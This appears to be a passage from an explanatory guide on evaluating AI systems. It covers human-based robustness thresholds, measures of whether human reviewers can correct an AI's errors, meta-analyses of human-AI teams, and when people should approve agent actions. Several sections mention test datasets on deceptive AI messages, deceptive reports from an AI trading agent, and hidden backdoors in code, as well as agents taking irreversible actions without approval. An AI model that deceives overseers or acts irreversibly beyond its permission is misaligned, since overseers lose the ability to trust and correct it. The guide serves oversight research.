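A red team's findings can't be turned into a failure rate. Thirty harmful replies from a week of determined effort show that the failures exist, but estimating how often ordinary users will meet them takes a random sample of ordinary use. Some findings are also artefacts. Sung ran competitions in which skilled writers composed questions that people could answer and models could not, and devised a score that is lower for ambiguous questions. One question was about the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. People got it right 67% of the time and models 8%, but part of the gap came from the question, because the sky in the painting has several colours.

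## Setting robustness requirements from what people can perceive

In a robustness test, the tester alters an input with a known answer and counts an error if the system's answer is now wrong. The test is fair only if the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a tester slightly blurs a head CT scan and a bleed detector stops flagging the bleed, the detector has failed. But a classifier that answers "dog" is arguably right if the tester has turned an image of a horse into something that looks like a dog. A person usually has to look at the altered input to tell these cases apart.

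A robustness requirement must include a limit on how large a change the system has to withstand. The limit can be mathematical or based on what people can still recognise.

### A mathematical limit

The usual mathematical limit is a *norm bound*. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which give the strength of each colour at each pixel. If x is the original image and δ is the list of changes, the bound is

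‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

This means no number in the list may change by more than ε. Researchers often set ε to 8/255, about 3% of the scale, for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as cats, horses and trucks. A system f is robust on an image with correct answer y if f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the bound. Tests approximate this by searching for the most damaging δ.

A program can check the bound without asking anyone, and different laboratories can compare their results. Searching for the worst case also suits systems that may face attacks. But the formula keeps the correct answer, y, fixed, so whoever chooses ε assumes that no permitted change alters it.

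Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best classifier correctly labelled 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but only 73.7% after a standard set of attacks altered them within the bound. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images the classifier got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence.

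By this rule, 727 of the images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. The rest showed no clear object. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole test, assuming that people would have been right on every image the classifier got right. A system as good as a person would seem to fail on one image in ten. Without the invalid images, the classifier's score rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

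Judgements from three raters on the research team are weak evidence for the exact figures. The correction is also one-sided, because nobody checked the images that the classifier got right, and some of those may have been invalid too. A better check would have outsiders label a random sample of all the altered images without knowing how the classifier had labelled them.

The norm bound also leaves out many changes that matter. Brightening every pixel by 20/255 exceeds the bound, although most people would still recognise the horse. Frost or a dirty lens can change pixels far more than that. A system can therefore pass a norm-bounded test and still fail in bad weather.

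### A limit measured on people

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, replaced ε with a limit that they measured in an experiment. Their principle is that a change which doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the system's either. They applied it to the task of recognising cars in photographs, as follows:

1. **Choose realistic changes.** They used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to select eight, including frost, blur, noise and changes in contrast.
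2. **Measure how large each change looks.** The same setting can have opposite effects, since brightening helps with a dark photograph and spoils a bright one. They therefore defined the *visual change* as Δᵥ = 1 − VIF, where VIF is an automatic estimate of how much visual information survives. Δᵥ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and 1 if nothing recognisable is left.
3. **Test people.** About 2,000 online participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose "car" or "not car". For each type of change there were 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 80,000 judgements, half of them on originals.
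4. **Find where people start to fail.** They sorted the altered images by Δᵥ, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.
5. **Write the requirement.** For frost the threshold was 0.84, so the requirement says that a system's accuracy must not fall as long as Δᵥ is at most 0.84.
6. **Test the system.** A program generates altered images up to the threshold and compares the system's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the originals.

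People are needed only for the third step. After that, the requirement is as easy to check by machine as a norm bound.

The thresholds vary a great deal with the type of change and the type of image. The table gives some of them for ordinary photographs (from the ImageNet collection) and for CIFAR-10's tiny images:

| Change | Photographs: accuracy holds up to | Photographs: same answer holds up to | Tiny images: accuracy holds up to |
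|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested |

A threshold from one kind of image can't be applied to another, but it seems stable within one kind. When Hu and colleagues recalculated the curves from random subsets containing 60% of the photographs, the results did not change significantly.

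Some of the human data collected for one type of change can also be reused for similar types. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 14 changes, 16 categories and 7,718 people. Four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way as each other, and so did five kinds of blur, so a team could measure people on one kind of noise and one kind of blur. It would still have to test the system on every kind, because the models performed better on one kind of noise than on another that people found equally hard.

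### Correct answers and consistent answers

The table has two columns for photographs because Hu and colleagues wrote two requirements. *Correctness-preservation* means that the system's accuracy must not drop when an image is changed within the range that people tolerate. *Prediction-preservation* means that the system must give the changed image the same answer as the original, right or wrong, as often as it does when the change is barely visible.

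Suppose a bleed detector is right on 90 of 100 clean scans. After blurring, it is still right on 90, but it now misreads ten that it had read correctly and correctly reads the ten that it had misread. It has preserved correctness, but its answer has changed on 20 scans. Conversely, a detector that reports no bleed on every scan, blurred or not, preserves its predictions perfectly but misses every bleed.

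Consistency is worth measuring because it requires no reference answers, so a hospital can check it on its own scans before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. It also reveals faults that accuracy misses. One of the seven models that Hu and colleagues tested on tiny compressed images ranked second at preserving correctness but last at preserving predictions. A safety requirement should normally include both consistency and correctness, and correctness should take priority if reference answers are available.

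### Setting the pass mark

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested, all now old, met either requirement with 95% confidence. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was right on 99.53% of the original photographs and 99.08% of the noisy ones, a shortfall of 0.45 percentage points. The rule adds a margin for uncertainty to the shortfall, here 1.645 × 0.61, or 1.0 point, and the total must be zero or less. With that much uncertainty, ResNet50 could have passed only by being at least 1.0 point more accurate on the noisy photographs than on the originals, which would have required an accuracy above 100%.

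The fact that every model failed is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. On photographs, most shortfalls in accuracy were half a percentage point or less. On the tiny images, they reached 8 points for one model under changes in contrast, which is a real weakness. A requirement with a tolerance, such as "no more than 2 points below accuracy on the originals, with 95% confidence", would pass ResNet50 on noise and still fail the model with the 8-point drop. Whoever sets the tolerance has to decide how many extra errors are acceptable, because the experiment on people can't determine that.

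The human threshold has a similar problem, because it depends on the size of the study. Suppose people are right on 95% of the originals. With 100 judgements at a given level of blur, their accuracy has to fall to 90% before the drop is statistically significant. With 1,000 judgements, a fall to about 94% is enough. The smaller study therefore sets the threshold at a heavier blur, and the system has to handle more blur only because fewer judgements were collected. It is better to decide beforehand what size of drop matters and then collect enough judgements to detect it.

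Viewing time matters too. Hu and colleagues chose 200 milliseconds to make the comparison between people and machines fair. That is sensible for a scientific comparison, but a radiologist can study a scan for minutes and would probably tolerate more blur than someone who only glances at it. When an experiment is used to set a safety requirement, its participants should have the same time, training and equipment as the people who now do the job.

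### Altered text

Text has no equivalent of a small change in brightness, because replacing even one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, pointed out that automatic attacks often change the meaning they are meant to preserve. To build their benchmark, AdvGLUE, they altered sentences from a standard set of language tasks, for example by swapping in synonyms, restructuring the sentence, or misspelling "foolish" as "fo01ish". Five trained raters then labelled each altered sentence, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

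The paper's best-known figure, that around 90% of the automatic alterations were invalid because they changed the meaning or confused people, is higher than its detailed results support. Programs removed most of the discarded sentences before any rater saw them, either because they altered too many words or because they failed to fool other models. Whether a sentence fools a model has no bearing on whether its meaning changed. For attacks that change individual words, raters rejected between 53% and 71% of the sentences they saw, depending on the task. Even these rates make an unchecked test of this kind nearly worthless.

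The human check can also miss flawed examples. With only five raters, a sentence that 40% of readers would label differently still has a 34% chance of passing. In one pair of questions in AdvGLUE, an attack replaced "influenced" with "infected", so one question asks which strangers have most "infected your life" and the other asks who has had "the greatest influence on your life". The reference answer is still that the questions are equivalent, and raters probably guessed the intended word. A model that labels the questions as different is marked wrong, even though its answer fits the literal wording better.

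AdvGLUE's tasks have a few fixed labels, but a chatbot can give many acceptable replies to one prompt, so raters need to check whether the same replies would still be acceptable after the prompt is altered. A spelling mistake or a change of word order in "What is the maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult?" can leave the acceptable replies unchanged, but replacing "an adult" with "a baby" changes them. The same check matters in tests of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. If rewording has made a request harmless, answering it is not a safety failure, and counting it as one makes the attack look more effective than it was. Raters can judge this from the original and altered prompts alone, and it is better not to show them the chatbot's reply, which could sway them.

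Such tests also need rechecking as models improve. Sung scored four sets of supposedly difficult questions and found that one, Bamboogle, was easier for models than for people, so a good score on it no longer shows that a model can handle what people can.

### When people disagree about the original

Everything so far assumes that people agree about the unaltered input. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) checked this by having 2,571 people sort the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes with no time limit. This gave about 51 judgements per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, keeps the full spread of answers. People disagreed about some images, partly because the images are only 32 pixels wide.

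Peterson and colleagues argue that the spread of people's answers is a better target than a single "true" label. To compare a system's probabilities q with the shares p of people who chose each class c, they use the *cross-entropy*, −Σ p(c) log q(c), where lower is better. If 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog, a system that gives 99% to cat and 1% to dog scores 1.85, while one that gives 60% and 40% scores 0.67. Ordinary accuracy rates both systems equally, since "cat" is the top answer of both. Eight types of network trained on the spread of answers did better on new images than the same networks trained on single labels, with an average gain of 1 percentage point on similar images and 2 points on very different ones. They were also harder to attack and less confident when wrong.

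To set a robustness requirement, testers therefore need to record how much people disagree about each original image before altering it. Otherwise they will attribute to the blur disagreement that was there from the start. The requirement can then differ between images people agree on and images they don't. If, say, at least 90% of people agree on the original, the system must give that answer throughout the tolerated range of alteration. If people are split, the system may give any answer that a substantial share of them chose, but it must not report high confidence, and in a safety-critical use it should pass the case to someone who can get more information.

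The extra information matters because some of these disagreements, like some disagreements about safety ratings, have a factual answer. If a sharper photograph, a better scan or a laboratory test can provide it, the answer should replace the vote.

### Where people are a poor standard

The most obvious objection is that some systems see better than people. Shen and colleagues compared 21 models with people across the whole range of visual change (Δᵥ), from none to total. Their main index divides a model's average shortfall in accuracy by people's average accuracy, then subtracts the result from 1. If people average 80% and the model falls short by an average of 8 points, the index is 0.9. A lead at one level of change doesn't cancel a shortfall at another, and a separate index measures the leads. No model matched people's accuracy over the full range, and blur caused the largest gaps. But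 under Gaussian noise, the three best models beat people once Δᵥ passed 0.85. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well lead over more of the range.

A requirement set at the human threshold works as a minimum, but it is too low for a system that can do better than people. A team can also test beyond the threshold with noise and frost, which hide information without changing what was photographed. The label "car" is still a fair reference answer when nobody can make out the car. If an attack draws a new object into the image, or if text is edited, the original label may no longer be true, so people have to check the result.

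Other systems work on inputs that nobody can read, such as raw network traffic or thousands of gene measurements. Even for images, the visual-change measure covers only changes to pixel values, and Shen and colleagues note that it can't handle geometric changes such as rotation. Software testers have an alternative called *metamorphic testing*, in which someone states a relation that must hold between outputs. For example, a fraud detector should give the same result when the columns of a table change order, and a laboratory model should tolerate variation within the known error of the instrument. This method still relies on human judgement, but an expert judges one rule instead of thousands of inputs, and a mistake in that rule makes every test built on it wrong.

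The hardest cases are harmful changes that people can't see, such as an attacker's invisible alteration to an image that makes a classifier fail. The human-based requirement covers these in principle, since an invisible change has a Δᵥ of 0. But the test would probably miss them, because Hu and colleagues draw their alterations at random and measure average performance, while an attacker looks for one that works. A system that faces attackers therefore also needs a worst-case search, with people checking a sample of what the search finds.

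An invisible change can also remove the detail that matters. Suppose an archive compresses head scans so that a general audience can't tell them from the originals, but the compression erases faint bleeds. Participants drawn from that audience would report no loss, and a requirement based on their answers would allow that level of compression as safe. Using radiologists as participants would help, though they may miss faint bleeds even on the originals. A safer test uses scans of patients whose bleeds a later examination confirmed, and compares how many bleeds the detector finds before and after compression.

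## Finding out whether a person can correct the AI

A reviewer can improve an AI system's decisions only if they are right on some of the cases the system gets wrong and can recognise those cases. An organisation can test this before hiring anyone by having people and the AI answer the same cases separately, scoring both against reference answers, and comparing their errors case by case.

A person can correct an AI only where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and overall accuracy doesn't show how often that happens. If a radiologist and a bleed detector each read 90% of scans correctly but fail on the same scans, the radiologist can't correct any of the detector's errors. If they fail on different scans, at least one of them is right about every scan, and the remaining problem is knowing which one when they disagree.

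### Opportunity, override risk and the oracle

The *opportunity* is the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. The *override risk* is the share in which the AI is right and the person is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write them as follows:

Ω = P(H = 1, A = 0)

R = P(H = 0, A = 1)

H is 1 if the person's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and A does the same for the AI. An *oracle* is an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever either of them has one. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity:

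O = P(A = 1) + Ω

The oracle gives the upper limit on what choosing between the person's answer and the AI's can achieve, though nobody can build one because it would have to know the correct answers already. Its gain in accuracy over the better of the two is the smaller of Ω and R. If the AI is more accurate than the person, this gain is Ω, the share of cases in which the oracle improves on the AI.

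A real selector makes mistakes. Suppose it picks the person's answer in a share c of the opportunity cases, which corrects errors, and in a share s of the override-risk cases, which spoils correct answers. Then:

accuracy = P(A = 1) + cΩ − sR

The selector beats the AI only if cΩ is larger than sR, which is hard to achieve when the AI is already good. In an invented example, a bleed detector is right on 95% of scans. Radiologists reading alone are right on 30% of the scans it gets wrong and 90% of those it gets right. The opportunity is then 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5% of scans, and the override risk is 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%. A selector that used the radiologist's reading in every opportunity case would still lose the whole gain if it also used that reading in about 16% of the override-risk cases.

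If the AI is accurate, radiologists also have to read many scans to encounter enough of its errors, since 1,000 random scans would contain only about 50. Evaluators can reduce this reading by first running the AI on a large set of scans. The radiologists then read all the scans it got wrong and a random sample of those it got right, mixed together, and the evaluators weight the results to match the proportions of the two groups in the full set.

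### A test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues ran this comparison on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. In some, raters judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Others tested cultural knowledge, fact-finding, or telling which of two replies a user had preferred. Each question received three judgements without help and three with each of two kinds of AI help, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 raters recruited online. The most common of the three answers in each condition counted as the human answer.

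Without help, the raters compared with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People were right on 49.8 + 12.7 = 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 49.8 + 15.5 = 65.3%. An oracle would have scored 49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5 = 78.0%, which is 12.7 points more than Sonnet. No selector could have helped with the remaining 22.0%, where both were wrong.

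The choice matters only on the 28.2% of questions that exactly one of them got right. Always trusting Sonnet gives the right answer on 55% of those (15.5 out of 28.2), so a selector has to be right more than 55% of the time to improve on that. Tossing a coin would lower total accuracy to 63.9%, and choosing correctly three times out of four would raise it to 71%.

The opportunity would have been 21.7% if people had done as well on the questions Sonnet got wrong as they did overall. It was much smaller because people and Sonnet tend to get the same questions wrong. Sonnet's errors overlap even more with those of another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the questions held out for testing, an oracle choosing between the two models would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for an oracle choosing between people and one of the models. People were less accurate than Gemini overall,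 but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. An organisation planning to use a second model as a reviewer should therefore also test whether the two models make the same errors.

These figures don't estimate the opportunity in a typical deployed system, because Shi and colleagues deliberately kept tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected datasets most often because models already did too well on them. In a test for hidden backdoors in code, for example, the screening model scored 95.8%, which limits the opportunity to 4.2%.

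### Which errors people correct

The total also doesn't show which kind of error people correct. On household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet was better at avoiding needless refusals: it correctly accepted 15 safe instructions that people refused, while people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. The strengths were reversed on reports from an AI trading agent. People cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet had called deceptive and wrongly flagged two that Sonnet had cleared, but they missed four deceptive reports that Sonnet caught.

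So a reviewer could reduce dangerous actions in the first task and false accusations in the second. An organisation that cares mainly about one kind of error needs a separate two-by-two table for each kind.

Comparing people's answers with the AI's sometimes reveals a fault that can be fixed without a reviewer. In the cultural questions, Sonnet marked each proposed answer true or false, and nearly every question had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23, but when it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Using people's answers whenever Sonnet marked several would have gained about 6 points on this dataset, but telling Sonnet that there is usually one true answer might achieve much of the same gain without human review.

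### What happens when people see the AI's work

In the tests described so far, people and the AI answered separately, but a reviewer usually sees the AI's output. Shi and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet gave the rater up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence levels. In the other, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, left the rest to the rater, and combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

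Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its candidates. On those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. People did better on the questions that the models got right, by 7.3 and 11.5 points, which is why the totals barely moved. The published rates give the following breakdown:

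| Help for people | Compared with | Both right | Only people right | Only model right | Both wrong | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 49.8% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 54.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| None | Gemini | 49.2% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 23.4% | 76.6% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 56.5% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

With subtasks, people scored about one point higher than Gemini alone, but the opportunity shrank from 13.2% to 8.0%, which an organisation that looked only at accuracy would miss. The higher accuracy is a small but real benefit if the person makes the final decision, but the help made people worse at catching the model's errors. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

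Giving raters a list of alternatives did not protect them from a wrong suggestion. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the user preference questions. Subtasks left people little to work out for themselves. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of them.

Help can even turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini answered correctly, but the three raters saw only its subtasks, which contained different pre-filled names and dates, and each rater arrived at a different wrong director.

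The evidence that help caused the fall is not conclusive. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They tested each kind of help with only one model. The assistants couldn't search the web, although the models could when they answered the fact-finding and cultural questions themselves. This probably explains part of the 26-point drop in accuracy on fact-finding with candidate answers. The raters were also online workers, and professionals who know how a system usually behaves may be harder to mislead.

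*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with some of the same researchers, did not find such a fall. It showed people the two most likely answers from a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was correct. Where the suggestion was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. In both studies, people benefited mainly by adopting correct suggestions. It remains unclear whether seeing wrong ones makes people less accurate than they would be alone.

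### Whether anything can tell who is right

A large opportunity is useful only if something can identify the cases in which to use the person's answer. The obvious signal is confidence. A rule can keep the AI's answer when the AI is confident and use the person's when it isn't. Shi and colleagues tried such rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI alone. Picking rules after seeing the results makes them look better than they are, so the true average is probably lower.

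That average gives a dataset of 58 test questions as much weight as one of 1,227. With all the questions pooled, the best of the simple rules produced a real but small gain, raising Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, out of a possible 79.1%.

The models' stated confidence was a weak guide to whether their answers were right, because they were often confidently wrong. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where chance is 50%. Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question five times and check whether the answers agree. On the unsafe household instructions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people would have corrected, so a rule based on agreement kept Sonnet's answer.

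Xu and colleagues had a similar result, with an opportunity of 8.9% and a gain of only 0.4 points over the AI alone. But using the AI's confidence to decide when to rely on people can improve accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 chatbot-written sentences. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of them. When people's majority verdict replaced the AI's on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, because people were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to the AI's confidence being fairly well calibrated and to people's accuracy falling less than the AI's on the sentences that were hard for the AI.

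A team that has run the test can check the same conditions by grouping the cases by the AI's confidence and comparing people's accuracy with the AI's in each group. If people are no more accurate than the AI in any group, even the one where it is least confident, a deferral rule based on confidence alone won't improve accuracy. The team would need to find a different signal or spend the review budget on something else.

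### Mistakes that distort the test

The people in the test need the same information, time and training as the eventual reviewers. Shi and colleagues removed the earlier conversation from their user-preference questions. In one question, both models treated it as out of place that a reply ended by asking about a film. The user had preferred that reply, possibly because they had mentioned a film earlier. We can't tell from this whether the models lacked judgement or only context. Similarly, a radiologist may do better than the AI only because they can read the patient's history.

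The number of people judging each case also affects measured accuracy. On the cultural questions, three raters voting together were right 71.0% of the time, while the average individual was right 60.2% of the time. A hospital that will have one radiologist check each scan needs to measure radiologists individually, because a panel's vote would overstate what one reviewer can correct.

Shi and colleagues describe two faults in their data that would have distorted their results. On the fact-finding questions, the group without help had about seven answers per question because older records were included, while the other groups had about three. More votes make a panel more accurate, so the group without help looked better than it should have. On the cultural questions, their software discarded answers in unexpected formats. This removed 26% of the answers from people without help but almost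 none from those working with subtasks, whose screens enforced a format. The discarded answers accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset. Comparing the number of usable answers in each group would reveal both faults.

Small tests are also imprecise. If the opportunity is around 13%, a random sample of 300 cases gives a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points, and 1,000 cases give about ±2 points. A sample of 300 is enough to learn whether an opportunity exists, but may be too small to show whether it is larger than the override risk.

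### When people decide with the AI's advice

Most experiments on human–AI teams give people the AI's advice and let them make the final decision, which is also how many reviewers work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each experiment, it compares the team with the *better of the two*: the people alone or the AI alone, whichever had the higher average score. This standard is easier to meet than the oracle, which chooses between the two case by case.

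The experiments used different measures, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.2 means the team scored 2 points lower on average.

The average g was −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so teams did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. They still did considerably better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. An experiment on fake hotel reviews shows how both results can hold. People alone detected the fakes with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and people advised by the AI with 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

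The same experiment included a bird identification task, with an equally accurate AI and the same screen design. People alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. This fits the wider pattern, in which the team beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer becomes less useful as the AI improves, unless the reviewer has information or skills that the AI lacks.

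The experiments varied widely, so the average is a poor prediction for any one system. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro warns that many organisations "may be overestimating the effectiveness of their current systems" and advises them to measure it.

The AI in these experiments was mostly older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found that teams still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an average g of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Excluding outlying experiments shrank the average to −0.20. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but better models have evidently not removed it. Teams did better when people and the AI handled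 different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies and could have other causes.

### Learning from feedback

These averages may underestimate what an experienced reviewer can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable.

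Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The average g against the better of the two was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence is tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with an average g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that explanations make advice more convincing whether or not it is right, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

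The result with both explanations and feedback comes from only 24 of the 370 measurements, and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. An organisation could find out whether feedback makes a difference on its own task by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

Feedback is also harder to provide in real use than in an experiment. A radiologist may learn of a missed bleed only if the patient returns, and someone who reviews job applications never learns how the rejected candidates would have performed. If the reference answers are wrong, reviewers learn to repeat the errors. Where reliable answers exist, it is better to test people after some practice and again later. Jain and colleagues found that as raters gained experience, even the most useful form of help stopped helping, and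 some other forms became harmful.

### When a person is needed for legitimacy

There may be reasons besides accuracy to have a person decide. The law may require it, or someone who loses a benefit or a job may be entitled to have another person hear their case. If so, a reviewer is worth having even if the AI alone would make fewer mistakes.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They see a use for comparing the team with people alone when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. The AI alone is then not an option, so the gain of 0.64 over people working alone matters more to the decision than the loss of 0.23. They add that a person may be worth including to prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. This second point is still about performance, so the test can examine it by weighting each error by how serious it is.

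The requirements are different when the person's role is to make the decision legitimate. The person must give reasons for the decision and be able to change the outcome, unlike the advisory group in England's 2020 grading dispute. They must also consider what the affected person says, including facts the AI never received. If they see only the AI's recommendation and nearly always agree with it, the affected person has not had a meaningful hearing.

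The test still applies to a reviewer who hears appeals, but the pass mark is different. The reviewer must recognise a fair share of the AI's errors among the cases people contest, because an appeal can't correct a mistake the reviewer doesn't recognise, but doesn't have to outperform the AI across all cases. The organisation can check this with past appeals whose correct outcome later became clear. Where the dispute is about values and no reference answer exists, the organisation can't calculate an opportunity and must instead justify its choice of who decides.

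The organisation should also measure and publish how many extra errors the required review causes. Suppose the AI alone would make 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 and the review raises that to 60. Requiring a person to decide then means that ten more people per 1,000 receive a wrong decision. A legislature or regulator might reasonably accept those extra errors in decisions about someone's liberty but not in reading scans. In either case, the organisation cannot list the reviewer as a safeguard against error, because the review increases errors.

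## Choosing which decisions a person reviews, and when

Even a reviewer who can correct an AI system has time to check only some of its decisions. The organisation therefore has to choose which decisions a person reviews, and whether they do so before the system acts, while it acts or afterwards.

### Before, during or after the action

Suppose an AI agent maintains customer accounts at a bank. With *approval*, a reviewer in the loop accepts or rejects each change before it happens. With *intervention*, a reviewer on the loop can stop the agent as it works. With *review afterwards*, someone checks finished changes and undoes the bad ones. This doesn't delay the changes, but some harm may be irreversible by then, and the review can only help prevent it from happening again.

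The main reasons to require approval are that a mistake would be severe and that nobody could undo it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to clean up a downloads folder. The agent can move an image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The instruction covers both actions, but the agent needs to ask first only if it plans to delete the image permanently.

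Many actions can be reversed only for a limited time. A wrong account number on a supplier's record is harmless until the next payment goes out. If the bank pays suppliers on Fridays, a check on Thursday is early enough, but a monthly audit is too late. A specification should state how long each kind of action stays reversible and require review within that time.

Kandikatla and Radeljić match the timing of human review to the level of risk. They want a person involved in each decision when the risk is high or medium, and a person monitoring when it is low. They acknowledge that review causes delays, which can be harmful in a medical emergency. The level of risk is therefore not enough to decide the timing in such cases, because waiting for approval may be more dangerous than the error the review would prevent.

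Intervention works only if the reviewer has enough time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm to notice the sign, understand it and act. If an agent sends 40 emails a minute and its supervisor needs two minutes to realise that they are going to the wrong people, 80 have gone out before the supervisor can stop it. Gaube and colleagues add that intervening takes effort, causes delay and can do harm when the intervention is wrong. For instance, stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

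The choice also depends on whether checking the work is easier than doing it. A reviewer can compare a refund with an invoice in seconds. Checking a long legal analysis may take as long as writing one, and a reviewer with five minutes will approve or reject it without reading it. The organisation can ask the agent for something easier to check, such as the exact passage behind each claim, or have the reviewer approve the plan before the agent spends a day on the work. If neither is possible, the organisation should give the reviewer enough time for a full check or have a person do the task.

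Approval can fail even when the reviewer has plenty of time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that requests for approval can be too frequent, too technical, or too late to affect the decision that matters. For example, an agent asks too late if it negotiates a contract's price by email and only then requests permission to send the contract. The same work recommends using code for checks that code can do faster and more reliably, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit. For long tasks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes asynchronous approval, in which the agent pauses, notifies somebody and resumes once they agree. This removes the pressure to answer at once if the task can wait.

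### When no person can react in time

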